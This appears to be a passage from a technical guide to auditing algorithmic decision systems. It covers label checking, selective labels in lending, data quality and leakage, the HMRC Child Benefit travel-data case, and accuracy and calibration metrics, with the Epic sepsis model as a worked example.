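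A third reviewer can settle the claims on which the first two disagree. The auditor then compares the reviewers' results with the original labels, separately for each group. If the reviewers confirm 27 of the 30 fraud labels in group A but only 15 of the 30 in group B, the original fraud labels were wrong five times as often in group B (50%) as in group A (10%).

The sample must include claims that nobody labelled as fraud. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) checked labels that an AI model had given to job postings. About 95% of the postings the model flagged were correct, but the main estimate calculated from the labels was nearly 40% too low because the model had failed to flag other cases. When fraud is rare, the auditor can sample flagged and unflagged claims separately, then weight the results.

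Relabelling only the cases where a model's prediction contradicts the label can introduce bias, although it takes less work. In a sample of 1.3 million LendingClub loans, *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026) found that such filtering disproportionately treated high-income defaulters as labelling errors. The model relied on income and predicted that these borrowers would repay.

Relabelling has limits even with a random sample. Two reviewers can share a prejudice, and they see only what the original investigator put in the file. They also can't say how a rejected job candidate would have performed.

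### Outcomes that nobody observes

Because of selective labels, the invented lender has no outcomes for the 4,180 of its 10,000 applications that it refused. The missing share can be much larger. *Hidden Tails* uses LendingClub data for 2012, when the platform rejected 337,277 of 390,644 applications, or 86%.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains how a model is affected when outcomes are recorded only for some cases. A lender wants to know P(repays | data), the probability that an applicant with certain recorded data will repay. A model trained on past loans instead estimates P(repays | data, approved), the probability of repayment among applicants with those data whom the lender approved.

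Suppose the lender's stricter officers handle 1,000 applications from the middle band, with scores from 0.85 to 0.90. They approve 500 applicants, of whom 460 (92%) repay. Of the 500 they refuse, 380 would have repaid, though nobody can know this. The true repayment rate for the band is therefore 840 / 1,000 = 84%. The officers picked better risks because they noticed things that the model's input data omit, such as a debt paid off last month. A model trained on these loans would give applicants with similar recorded data a score of about 0.92, because the repayment rate in its training data includes the effect of the officers' judgement.

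If the officers had used only the recorded data, approved and refused applicants with identical data would be comparable, and the estimate would be sound. Statisticians call such missing outcomes "missing at random". Kozodoi and colleagues think Monedo came close to this because it automated its approvals. Even then, a lender that refuses everyone who scores below 0.85 has no outcomes for them, so its model has to extrapolate.

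At Monedo, 39% of the loans accepted in the usual way went bad, compared with 66% of the 1,967 it approved at random, which included many it would normally have refused. Monedo usually accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If both sets of applicants came from the same population, these figures imply that 73% to 84% of the people it refused would have defaulted and the other 16% to 27% would have repaid.

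Courts and child welfare agencies also observe some outcomes only for certain cases. A judge learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only after releasing the defendant. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes that agencies observe some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only for families they chose to investigate. Decisions can also change outcomes. For instance, extra care may make patients healthier, so Obermeyer and colleagues checked that the programme had no large effect on the health measures they used.

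Missing outcomes don't affect every fairness measure. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that an auditor can calculate selection rates without knowing any outcomes. Calculating error rates requires outcomes for everyone, including rejected applicants, and repayment rates among approved borrowers can mislead if the lender applied stricter standards to one group.

### How the gap enters retraining

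*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a cycle in which a lender introduces a model, people apply and may change their behaviour in response, the model scores them, and the lender observes outcomes only for those it approves. The lender then retrains the model on these outcomes, and the cycle repeats.

The consequences depend on the direction of the error. If the retrained model scores everyone in the middle band at 0.92, the software will approve them all without asking an officer. The lender will lose money, but within two years it will have outcomes for all of them, so the next model can correct the mistake.

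An error in the other direction can last indefinitely. Suppose the old loans include only 20 self-employed borrowers, and 6 of them defaulted by bad luck, although the long-run default rate for this group is 10%. The new model scores self-employed applicants at about 0.70, and the lender refuses them all. The lender therefore never receives the repayments that would show the model is wrong, and the model looks accurate in the lender's data.

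Fraud investigations can create a feedback loop because investigators find fraud only in the claims they open. If a model sends them mostly to one neighbourhood, most of the fraud they find will be there, and the next model, trained on those findings, will learn to send them there again.

The evidence on how much damage these loops do is mixed. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a lender that retrained its model 500 times on accepted loans. The model improved as the data grew, but the bad-loan rate among the applicants it ranked as safest stayed about 6 percentage points higher, on average, than with a model trained on all applicants. The lender wouldn't have noticed from its own records, because tests on accepted applicants put this rate at about 1.4% when it was about 21%. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025), in *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, found that accuracy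 declined slightly with repeated training on surviving borrowers. Neither study found a runaway collapse in performance, but a small average loss could still hide the complete exclusion of a small group.

### Learning about the people a system refused

The most direct remedy is to approve some applicants at random, whatever their scores. If the lender approved 300 middle-band applicants at random, it could estimate the band's repayment rate to within about 5 percentage points. The method needs few assumptions, but it works only if officers don't interfere with the selection and the log records which approvals were random. It is also expensive, and defaults hurt borrowers as well as the lender. About 1,300 of Monedo's 1,967 random loans went bad. The lender could limit the experiment to applicants just below the threshold, but it would then learn nothing about those further down. Courts could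 hardly use this method to decide which defendants to release.

An auditor can sometimes get similar evidence from past decisions, because some officers are more lenient than others. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops this approach, which researchers had earlier used to study bail judges. Suppose the lender assigns middle-band applications to officers at random, so that strict and lenient officers each receive 1,000 similar cases. The strict officers approve 500 applicants, of whom 460 repay, and the lenient officers approve 800, of whom 700 repay. The 300 extra approvals bring 240 extra repayments, so the repayment rate among applicants whom only the lenient officers would approve is about 80%.

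For this comparison, the lender only needs to record who decided each case. The comparison is valid only if applicants are assigned to officers at random, lenient officers approve everyone the strict ones would, and officers affect repayment only through the approval itself. If lenient officers also offered lower interest rates, the comparison would fail. It can't be used where software makes every decision, and it gives no information about the 200 applicants whom even the lenient officers refused.

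For these people, the auditor can calculate bounds, the lowest and highest repayment rates consistent with the evidence. If none of the 200 would have repaid, the rate for the band is 700 / 1,000 = 70%. If all of them would have repaid, it is 900 / 1,000 = 90%. The auditor can narrow this range by assuming that the repayment rate among these applicants would have been no higher than the 80% just calculated.

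| Evidence used | Lowest repayment rate | Highest repayment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strict officers' cases | 46% | 96% |
| Lenient officers' cases | 70% | 90% |
| Lenient officers' cases, with the added assumption | 70% | 86% |

Bounds reflect the uncertainty from missing outcomes, but they may be too wide to support a conclusion. The strict officers' cases alone could not show whether the band's true rate is above the 90% approval threshold. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates only by assuming that the recorded data fully account for which outcomes are missing and that every kind of applicant had some chance of approval. The second assumption fails for the lender's applicants below 0.85. The first is hard to defend if the records for approved and rejected applicants differ. For example, LendingClub's files give the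 requested amount for rejected applications, but for issued loans they can give a smaller amount that its credit department set.

Lenders often prefer to guess the missing outcomes, a practice known as reject inference. One version labels applicants as bad risks if several experts consistently refuse them, so any prejudice the experts share would also end up in the labels. Kozodoi and colleagues tested nine methods on Monedo's random loans, and only four did better overall than ignoring the refused applicants. The best reduced the rate of bad loans among approved applicants from 23.9% to 22.1%. Labelling every refused applicant as bad, the simplest method, raised it to 31.4%.

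*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examined the use of reject inference at a German bank, which had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications and seen 169 defaults. It concluded that the bank's data could not determine the quantity the method was meant to correct. It also cites newer work by Scarone and Baeza-Yates in which reject inference during repeated retraining raised accuracy while recall, the share of relevant cases that a model catches, collapsed. An auditor who finds guessed labels in the training data should therefore ask for some real outcomes to test them against. For refused applicants, these can come only from approvals the lender would not normally have made.

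## Checking the coverage and quality of training and input data

A training set with sound labels can still leave people out, contain wrong values, or include information that nobody has at the time of a real decision. GAO's guide has eight practices for data, numbered 2.1 to 2.8, and an auditor can arrange them as the steps of a review:

| Step | Practice | Evidence to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | 2.1 | Provenance records, data inventories and dictionaries |
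| Completeness and accuracy | 2.2 | The organisation's reliability assessments, its corrections, samples of training data |
| Filled-in or artificial values | 2.5 | The original data, the altered data and the models that produced the changes |
| Representativeness | 2.2, 2.7 | Samples of training data, the laws and policies that apply |
| Choice of variables | 2.4 | Original, derived and filtered data, and the process for selecting variables |
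| Separation of training and test data | 2.3 | Data schemas, the reasons for the division |
| Live inputs | 2.6, 2.7 | Samples from different periods and conditions |
| Security and privacy | 2.8 | Security plans, security and privacy assessments |

The other steps on the list depend on the last one, security. If anyone at the vendor can edit the training table without leaving a trace, an auditor who tests today's copy learns little about the copy used to train the model.

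### Where the data came from

GAO defines provenance as a record of where a piece of data originated and how and why it got to its present place. The auditor can trace a few fields back to their origins. The invented lender's income field might come from the application form in one year and payroll records in the next, so one column contains two different quantities.

Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026), in *PaMIR*, assembled 19 public datasets on credit defaults, with 1.24 million records, and found that provenance was often confused. The same loans appear in several re-uploads with different columns and row counts. The team rejected seven other datasets, including one in which somebody had shuffled each column separately, so the values in a row no longer belonged to the same loan. In another, a rule had generated the labels, yet Baesens and colleagues used that dataset in a 2026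 comparison of credit models.

Liashkov and colleagues keep a digital fingerprint for each source file. This short code is calculated from the file's contents and changes if anyone alters them. An auditor can ask the vendor for the fingerprint from the day of training and compare it with the fingerprint of the file the vendor hands over. A match shows that the file hasn't changed since training, though its contents may still be wrong.

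### Missing and wrong values

The auditor should count the empty fields separately for each group. Suppose the lender's data lack an income for 5% of the 8,000 applicants in group A and 30% of the 2,000 in group B. Overall, only 10% of incomes are missing, which may look acceptable. If the vendor drops the incomplete records, group B's share of the data falls from 20% to under 16%. If the vendor fills each gap with the median income, 600 members of group B appear to earn the same amount, and the model can't use income to separate the well paid from the badly paid among them. The auditor therefore needs the original data as well as the filled-in version.

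To check accuracy, the auditor draws a random sample of records and compares each field with a source document, such as a payslip or a credit bureau report. If 12 of 200 records contain an error, the true error rate is probably between 3% and 10%. Even if the auditor finds no errors in 200 records, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%. Comparisons between groups need larger samples. If 3 of 100 records are wrong in group A and 9 of 100 in group B, chance could explain the difference.

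An auditor can spot some errors without source documents. In one of the *PaMIR* datasets, for example, some credit scores were ten times too high, which was visible from the column's largest values.

### How noisier data lead to unequal accuracy

Suppose a lender's cutoff for approval is an 85% chance of repaying. In each of two groups, half the applicants have a 95% chance of repaying and the other half have a 70% chance. Members of group A have long credit histories, so the model can distinguish the two kinds of applicant, and the lender approves the safer half. Members of group B have short histories that all look alike, so the model gives them all the average score, 82.5%, and the lender refuses them all. The two groups are equally creditworthy, and the scores are right on average for both.

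Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found a milder form of this in the US mortgage market. They linked the credit records of 50 million consumers to property and marketing data and tested how well a widely used credit score predicted default. They measured the score's performance by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repays. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Performance was 7% to 9% lower for minority or low-income applicants. For people whose mortgage applications had failed, the researchers looked at defaults on other loans, such as car loans, which partly avoids the problem of selective labels.

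The gap in accuracy between groups could have come from the scoring model or the data. Training a separate model for each group barely narrowed it. Differences in the credit files, such as fewer loans and shorter histories, explained about half of it. Blattner and Nelson also estimated that making scores equally precise across groups would reduce the gap in approval rates by up to half. This estimate is less certain than the accuracy results because it comes from a simplified model of lending that leaves out interest rates.

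Later work in medicine also found that the data limited accuracy more than the type of model did. In *Label leakage unmasked*, Ben Ammar and Karamti (2026) used sixteen models of three kinds to predict autism screening results from basic personal and family data, and the AUCs of the three kinds differed by no more than 0.04. An auditor who finds that a model is less accurate for one group should therefore check how much information the data contain about that group before recommending a new model.

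### Comparing a dataset with an outside population figure

A simple test of representativeness is to compare a group's share of the data with its share of the population. *Auditing AI systems in practice*, a collection of checklists, gives the example of sex: if half the population is female, about half the sample should be too. The lender's 10,000 training records could pass this test and still be badly unbalanced:

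| Group | Share of population | Share of training data | Data share / population share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 60 | 38% | 49% | 1.29 |
| Women 60 and over | 12% | 1% | 0.08 |
| Men under 60 | 39% | 28% | 0.72 |
| Men 60 and over | 11% | 22% | 2.00 |
| All women | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Everyone 60 and over | 23% | 23% | 1.00 |

A dataset can match the population's proportions for sex and for age exactly and still contain almost no older women. Extra younger women make up the total for women, and extra older men make up the total for older people. The auditor has to compare combinations of characteristics, such as sex and age together, to find this kind of gap.

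To check whether chance could explain a gap, the auditor can calculate the standard error, the typical size of random variation in a sample of n records when the population share is p:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.12 × 0.88 / 10,000) = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points

The gap for older women is 11 points, more than 30 times as large, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

The result depends on the choice of population, because a census counts residents while the lender makes decisions about applicants. If few older women apply for loans, 1% may represent the applicants well, and the auditor should compare the training data with the application log instead. The census figure is then useful for investigating why older women don't apply. A group can also have the correct share of the data but too few records for the model to learn from. For example, a group that makes up 0.2%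 of both the population and the data has only 20 records in 10,000.

### Variables that stand in for protected characteristics

Other variables can carry the same information as race or sex, even if a vendor may correctly say that its model receives neither. Suppose 70% of the 2,000 applicants in group B and 10% of the 8,000 in group A live in one district. Group B then makes up 20% of all applicants but 64% of those in the district. If the model lowers the scores of people who live there, it affects members of group B seven times as often as members of group A.

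*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examines the very simple system that DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, used from 2012 to 2023 to look for students receiving grants they were not entitled to. DUO scored more than 350,000 students, giving higher risk scores to vocational students, younger students and those who lived near their parents. Auditors used group totals from the national statistics office to show that the rules disadvantaged students with a non-European migration background. In 2024 the government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation.

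Holstege and colleagues also tested a tool that needs no data on protected groups. It divides students into clusters with similar characteristics and looks for the cluster with the most high-risk classifications. The cluster it found contained many vocational students who lived near their parents. These characteristics largely repeat DUO's own criteria, and the auditors still needed the national totals to learn who met those criteria.

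An auditor can test for proxies by training a second model to predict group membership from the system's inputs. If this model does much better than guessing, deleting the group column has not removed the information about group membership. The test should use all the inputs together, since several weak predictors can be strong in combination.

A positive result doesn't prove that the system uses the information, or that using it is unjustified. Income, for example, may be related to group membership and still be directly relevant to repayment. EU law allows a criterion that disadvantages a protected group if it serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. The auditor should therefore ask why the developers chose each suspect variable, and compare the system's accuracy and selection rates with and without it.

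### Leakage from the future

Leakage occurs when the development or test data contain information that would not be available for a real decision. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, demonstrated it with 422,534 hospital admissions. They trained three models to predict deaths in hospital using only the diagnosis codes from the same stay. All three reached an AUC above 0.97, higher than published models that had much more information about each patient.

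The strongest predictors included codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. Hospitals finalise these codes only after the patient has left or died, so a doctor could never get a prediction based on them in time to use it.

Loan data can have the same fault. Records from the lending platform Bondora include 31 columns with information from after the loan decision. Only one of them has an AUC above 0.95 on its own, so Liashkov and colleagues' earlier test, which checked each column separately, missed the other 30. Together, those 30 predict default perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000. The 46 columns available to the lender at the time of application reach only 0.768.

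Another leak was in a dataset of US small-business loans. Of the loans whose term was a multiple of 12 months, 3.6% defaulted, compared with 87.7% of the others. This is probably because the term column recorded how long each loan actually lasted, and loans that ran to the end lasted a whole number of years.

Empty fields can leak too. In one dataset that the team rejected, a score was missing exactly when the borrower had defaulted.

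The auditor should check whether each column's value could have been known at the time of the decision. Ramadan and colleagues recommend judging this by the time the computer stored the value, because the date on an entry may be when the event happened rather than when it was recorded.

### Leakage between training and test data

Developers normally set some old cases aside as test data and measure the model's accuracy on them. If information from those cases gets into training, the model seems more accurate than it is. This problem, called leakage, is widespread in research. Roth (2026) recounts in *Which Leakage Types Matter?* that Kapoor and Narayanan reported in 2023 that leakage had affected 294 papers in 17 scientific fields. Their count had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by mid-2024.

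Their survey classified leaks but did not measure which kinds distort results most. Roth compared correct and faulty procedures on 2,047 datasets, and Sharma (2026) made the same comparison on eight in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), ten models lost about the same amount of accuracy when researchers removed two post-diagnosis variables.

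| Leak | Average increase in AUC | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Columns from after the loan decision | 0.232 | Liashkov and colleagues |
| Two variables from after a diagnosis | 0.05 | *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* |
| Choosing the best of several models by their test results | 0.040 | Roth |
| Target encoding before the split | 0.024 | Sharma |
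| Copies of a fifth of the test cases in the training data | 0.015 | Sharma |
| Rescaling numbers with the test cases included | About 0 | Roth, Sharma |

Target encoding replaces a category with the average outcome of its members. For example, a vendor might replace an employer's name with the default rate among borrowers who work there. If there are only two such borrowers and one is a test case, half of that rate comes from the outcome the model is supposed to predict. Sharma tested target encoding on a category that had no connection to the outcome. The encoding raised AUC by 0.059 when each category had about two members, and by 0.006 when each had fifty.

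These averages come from different datasets, so the ranking is only approximate. It still suggests that an auditor with little time should first check for columns containing data from after the decision, and then check whether the developers used test results to choose their model. Random splits can also hide a leak, because the model may be trained on later cases and tested on earlier ones. Roth found that this effect averaged 0.023 in data that changed over time. Testing on the most recent cases avoids it.

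### Faults in live inputs

A model trained on clean data can still receive bad data in use. The auditor should compare samples of live inputs with the training data and look for faults.

When a system matches records from several sources, it can link one person's record to someone else's. The auditor can check a random sample of matches by hand, and a sample of unmatched records for links the system missed. In a benefit with 6.9 million claimants, false matches for even 0.1% of them would affect 6,900 people.

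The units of a data field can change without notice. If a credit bureau starts reporting debts in thousands of dollars, an applicant who owes $20,000 appears to owe $20. The software keeps running and probably gives her a better score. To catch this, the auditor can compare each field's median, range and share of empty values by source and by day. Statistical drift measures automate part of this comparison.

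Fields also become outdated, like the paid-off debt in the invented applicant's file. The auditor can measure how long before the decision each field was last updated. Training data may hide the problem if the vendor used archived credit files that the bureau had since corrected, because the model then learned from cleaner data than it receives now. The auditor can check for this by comparing the inputs in the decision log with the archived files for the same applicants.

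### Travel records and Child Benefit in the UK

In 2025 the UK tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), suspended Child Benefit for thousands of eligible families after using travel records to look for claimants who had moved abroad. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) is the official investigation. The Home Office, the UK interior ministry, matched claimants with passenger data to identify those who seemed to have been away for more than 12 weeks. The data record intended travel, including trips that people then missed or cancelled.

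HMRC knew this. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff started by checking payroll data for signs that the claimant still had a job in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches. For the wider rollout in August 2025, HMRC had only temporary staff and thought the check was too complicated for them, so it moved the check to the end of the process.

The input data also changed, covering absences from a five-year period instead of 12 months, which nobody at HMRC had planned. HMRC did not notice until after the rollout had begun, because the share of claimants with a match had stayed about the same. Comparing the earliest travel dates in the two files would probably have revealed the change.

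HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payments at the start of each one. Some of the families had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home through Ireland, so the data contained no record of their return across the land border. According to the National Audit Office, 38% of the cases investigated were confirmed as ineligible, compared with 54% in the pilot. The comparison is imperfect, and HMRC attributes the difference to its decision to let people confirm their eligibility by phone.

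Counts of the families affected differ. The National Audit Office's press release *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* reports that more than 8,000 eligible claimants were affected, while The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports about 13,700 wrongful suspensions. The lower figure may leave out people HMRC cleared through payroll records.

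The travel data had some value. HMRC estimates that the rollout saved £60 million, and in the pilot 61% of enquiries found an ineligible claimant, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit checks. The damage came from suspending payments based on a match alone. When HMRC resumed in March 2026, it restored the payroll check at the start, added sea and rail journeys, and gave claimants a month to prove their eligibility before it suspended payments.

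### What documentation proves

A datasheet describes how a dataset's creators collected it, what it contains and which uses it suits. Galdon Clavell's *Checklist for AI Auditing*, written for the European Data Protection Board, tells auditors to check whether an organisation has documented its data sources, can trace its inputs and has a policy of keeping a sample of training data for audits. The sample matters most, because without data an auditor cannot test whether a datasheet or other documentation is accurate.

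People may ignore a dataset's description even when it is accurate. The hospital database that Ramadan and colleagues used comes with an explicit warning against using a stay's diagnosis codes to predict its outcome. They reviewed 100 studies based on this database or its previous version, which has a similar warning. Of the 92 studies that predicted an outcome within the same stay, 37 used the codes anyway.

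Data can comply with a document and still be unsuitable. HMRC's unplanned switch to five years of travel records was consistent with its data-sharing agreement, so an auditor who had checked only that agreement would have found nothing wrong.

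## Testing accuracy on past cases

After reviewing the labels and the data, an auditor can measure how often the model's predictions are right on held-out cases, meaning past cases with known outcomes that the developers did not use to build the model. GAO wants organisations to document their test plans well enough for auditors to reproduce the results, so repeating the vendor's test is a sensible first step. If the results differ, the vendor may have tested a different version of the model or used different cases.

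### Choosing the test cases

Testing on the most recent cases prevents leakage and also better reflects how the invented lender will use its model, which is to score next year's applicants. A random split takes the training and test cases from the same period and often from the same people.

A model can score much better on a random split of past data than on data from a later period. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) used readings taken every second on a Canadian coastguard ship. With a random split, two kinds of model scored almost as well on the test readings as on the training readings. When the researchers tested them on a later period, both did worse than predicting the average fuel consumption every time. In the random split, almost every test reading had neighbours from seconds earlier or later in the training data, so the models only had to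 fill small gaps.

When records are split at random, a borrower with three loans can end up in both the training and test data. *Leakage-Safe and Scheduler-Aware Machine Learning for Grid Job Runtime Prediction* (2026), on predicting how long computing jobs take, warns that repeated users inflate random-split scores in this way. The auditor can avoid this by keeping all of a borrower's records on the same side of the split.

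*Beyond IID* (2026) recommends test data that resemble the cases the model will be used on, so data from a later period aren't always the right test. If an agency wants a model to sort a backlog of claims from the same years as its training data, a random split is fair, and testing on a later period would understate the model's accuracy.

Another site is often an even harder test, because the people, staff and record-keeping all differ. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) calls a test in a different place, period or setting "external validation", and a test on the original population "internal validation". A deployer that buys a model needs external validation on its own cases, which the vendor may never have seen.

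### Sensitivity, false positives and precision

Suppose a benefits agency tests a fraud model on 10,000 past claims, of which 100 were fraudulent:

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The auditor can calculate several measures from these counts:

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
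| Prevalence | Frauds / all claims | 1% |
| Sensitivity, or recall | Flagged frauds / all frauds | 90% |
| False positive rate | Flagged honest claims / all honest claims | 10% |
| Precision, or positive predictive value | Flagged frauds / all flagged claims | 8.3% |
| Overall accuracy | Correct predictions / all claims | 90% |

The model catches 90% of the frauds and clears 90% of the honest claims, yet 11 of every 12 flags are wrong. Honest claims outnumber frauds by 99 to 1, so the 10% of honest claims that the model flags far outnumber the frauds it catches. Overall accuracy hides this problem, since a model that never flagged a claim would be 99% accurate.

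Precision depends heavily on prevalence:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

If 20% of the claims were fraudulent, the same sensitivity and false positive rate would give a precision of 69%. A vendor that tests its model on a sample with an unusually high share of fraudulent claims can therefore report a higher precision than its customers will get. The auditor should recalculate precision using the share of fraudulent claims among the deployer's own cases.

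### Ranking and calibration

All of these measures except prevalence change with the threshold. AUC (area under the curve), the ranking measure from the mortgage study, covers every threshold at once. To calculate it for loans, the auditor pairs every borrower who repaid with every borrower who defaulted:

AUC = (pairs in which the repayer has the higher score + half of the ties) / all pairs

Calibration is a separate matter. A model is well calibrated if, among borrowers with a score of 0.80, about 80% repay. Suppose two vendors score the same 1,000 past borrowers:

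| Borrowers | Repaid | Vendor 1's score | Vendor 2's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 380 (95%) | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 400 | 320 (80%) | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 200 | 120 (60%) | 0.60 | 0.75 |

There are 820 repayers and 180 defaulters, which makes 147,600 pairs of one repayer and one defaulter. The repayer scores higher in 86,400 pairs and ties in 42,800, so counting each tie as half, the AUC is 107,800 / 147,600 = 0.73. Both vendors have the same AUC because they rank the borrowers in the same order. But Vendor 1's scores match the repayment rates exactly, while Vendor 2's are too high by 9 percentage points on average. At its approval threshold of 0.90, the lender would approve the middle group on Vendor 2's scores, and a fifth of that group defaults.

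Van Calster and colleagues give an extreme example using a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged at 0.91, but the estimates would then be too low to justify major surgery, even for women who almost certainly have cancer.

### Audits in the Global South

Prevalence is also an issue in the few audits from poorer regions. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, counted fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of working systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia over the past decade. Latin American governments alone have 234 documented algorithms. The review draws mainly on six projects by the authors' own organisation, Eticas. Three were audits, of which only one has been published in full, and a fourth was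 a set of thirteen lighter assessments. The review reports four patterns:

- Developers choose targets because they are easy to predict, even if they don't measure what matters.
- Claims about performance fail once prevalence is considered.
- Systems score kinds of people who were missing from the training data.
- Bias remains after developers remove protected characteristics.

All four faults appear in one unreleased audit of a child-welfare model in an unnamed Latin American country, which used data on 3.9 million children. The model predicted whether a child would enter a programme that separates children from their families. The developers tried five possible targets and kept the one they could predict best. The model scored 16- and 17-year-olds even though its training data excluded them, and it gave Indigenous children higher scores without receiving any data on Indigenous status. Outsiders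 cannot check these findings, so they are better evidence that such faults occur than of how common they are.

The developers reported an AUC of 0.94. The alert threshold covered the 5% of children with the highest scores, and at that threshold the model flagged only 73% of the children who were separated. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the AUC was inflated because separation is rare, at about 3 in 1,000 children. Van Calster and colleagues reject this common criticism because AUC compares affected with unaffected cases, regardless of how many there are of each. They consider AUC incomplete rather than misleading.

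Sensitivity doesn't depend on prevalence either, but precision falls when the outcome is rare. The review doesn't report precision, but we can estimate it roughly from the other figures. Of 100,000 children, about 300 would be separated. The model would flag 5,000 children, including 219 of those 300, so about 4% of its alerts would be correct. That is 15 times the rate among all children. An alert may therefore be enough reason to offer a family help, but it hardly justifies an investigation.

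### The Epic sepsis model

The standard example of an external validation that contradicted a vendor involves Epic Systems' model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a US company that supplies hospital record software, released the model in 2018. It scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Healthcare Innovation reports that Epic based it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

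Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at their hospital in 2018 and 2019, and found an AUC of 0.63. With an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, or 67%. It flagged 6,971 stays, and only 12% of them involved sepsis.

In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the discrepancy to Malcom. Epic had taken its labels from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the start of sepsis to when clinicians intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and ignored scores from after clinicians had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis differently. His assessment is generous to Epic, since a warning is of little use to a doctor who has already ordered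 antibiotics.

Other hospitals had similar results. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, combined tests of the model from 11 sites and found an average AUC of 0.65, ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Epic's models for readmission and end-of-life care also fell short of the company's figures, but its model for predicting patient deterioration nearly matched them, with an AUC of 0.79 against the 0.80 Epic reported. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that vendors' figures are always inflated.

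In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. Three studies from 2026 tested it:

- Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it in use at four US health systems that had retrained it.
- Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a retrained copy at the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing clinicians the scores.
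- Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the version without retraining at three hospitals in the Boston area.

| Study | Hospital visits | AUC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 227,091 | 0.82 to 0.92 | 60% | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | 0.89 | 60% | 20% |
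| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The new version is clearly better. On the same patients at the four health systems, the old version had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 and about half the new version's precision. A 2025 study by Currey and Tarabichi, which Dutta and colleagues cite, also found an improvement, from 0.77 to 0.90. But most alerts are still false, and the results depend on several choices that a vendor's summary could easily leave out.

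To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed an alert threshold of 14 and another needed 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far too many alerts or far too few. The four health systems also left out 10% to 30% of their sepsis cases, because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. Measured accuracy also depends on how sepsis is defined. With the same scores, Dutta and colleagues found AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 for three official definitions.

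The researchers also found that the model was poorly calibrated, although it ranked visits well by risk. Its scores run from 0 to 100, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. When the researchers treated the scores as probabilities, the scores differed from the observed rates by 5 to 7 percentage points on average, even though only 1% to 3% of visits involved sepsis.

Changing the unit of analysis made the largest difference. The table counts each visit once, using the patient's highest score. For patients with sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began, so earlier false alarms didn't count. Patients without sepsis usually went home within hours, which left little time for false alarms. When the researchers instead checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed a score within eight hours, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 and precision from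 14.5% to 4%, or 24 false alerts for every correct one.

The other two studies found smaller drops when they analysed individual scores, perhaps partly because their hospitals had retrained the model. The problem would arise for the child-welfare model, which produces new scores every month, but it doesn't for a lender that scores each application once.

### How certain a result is

Auditors often use the bootstrap to calculate a confidence interval for these measures. The auditor draws a new sample of the same size from the test cases, allowing repeats, and calculates the measure again. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If the data include several scores or visits for one person, the auditor should sample people and include all the records of each person drawn, because records from the same person resemble each other.

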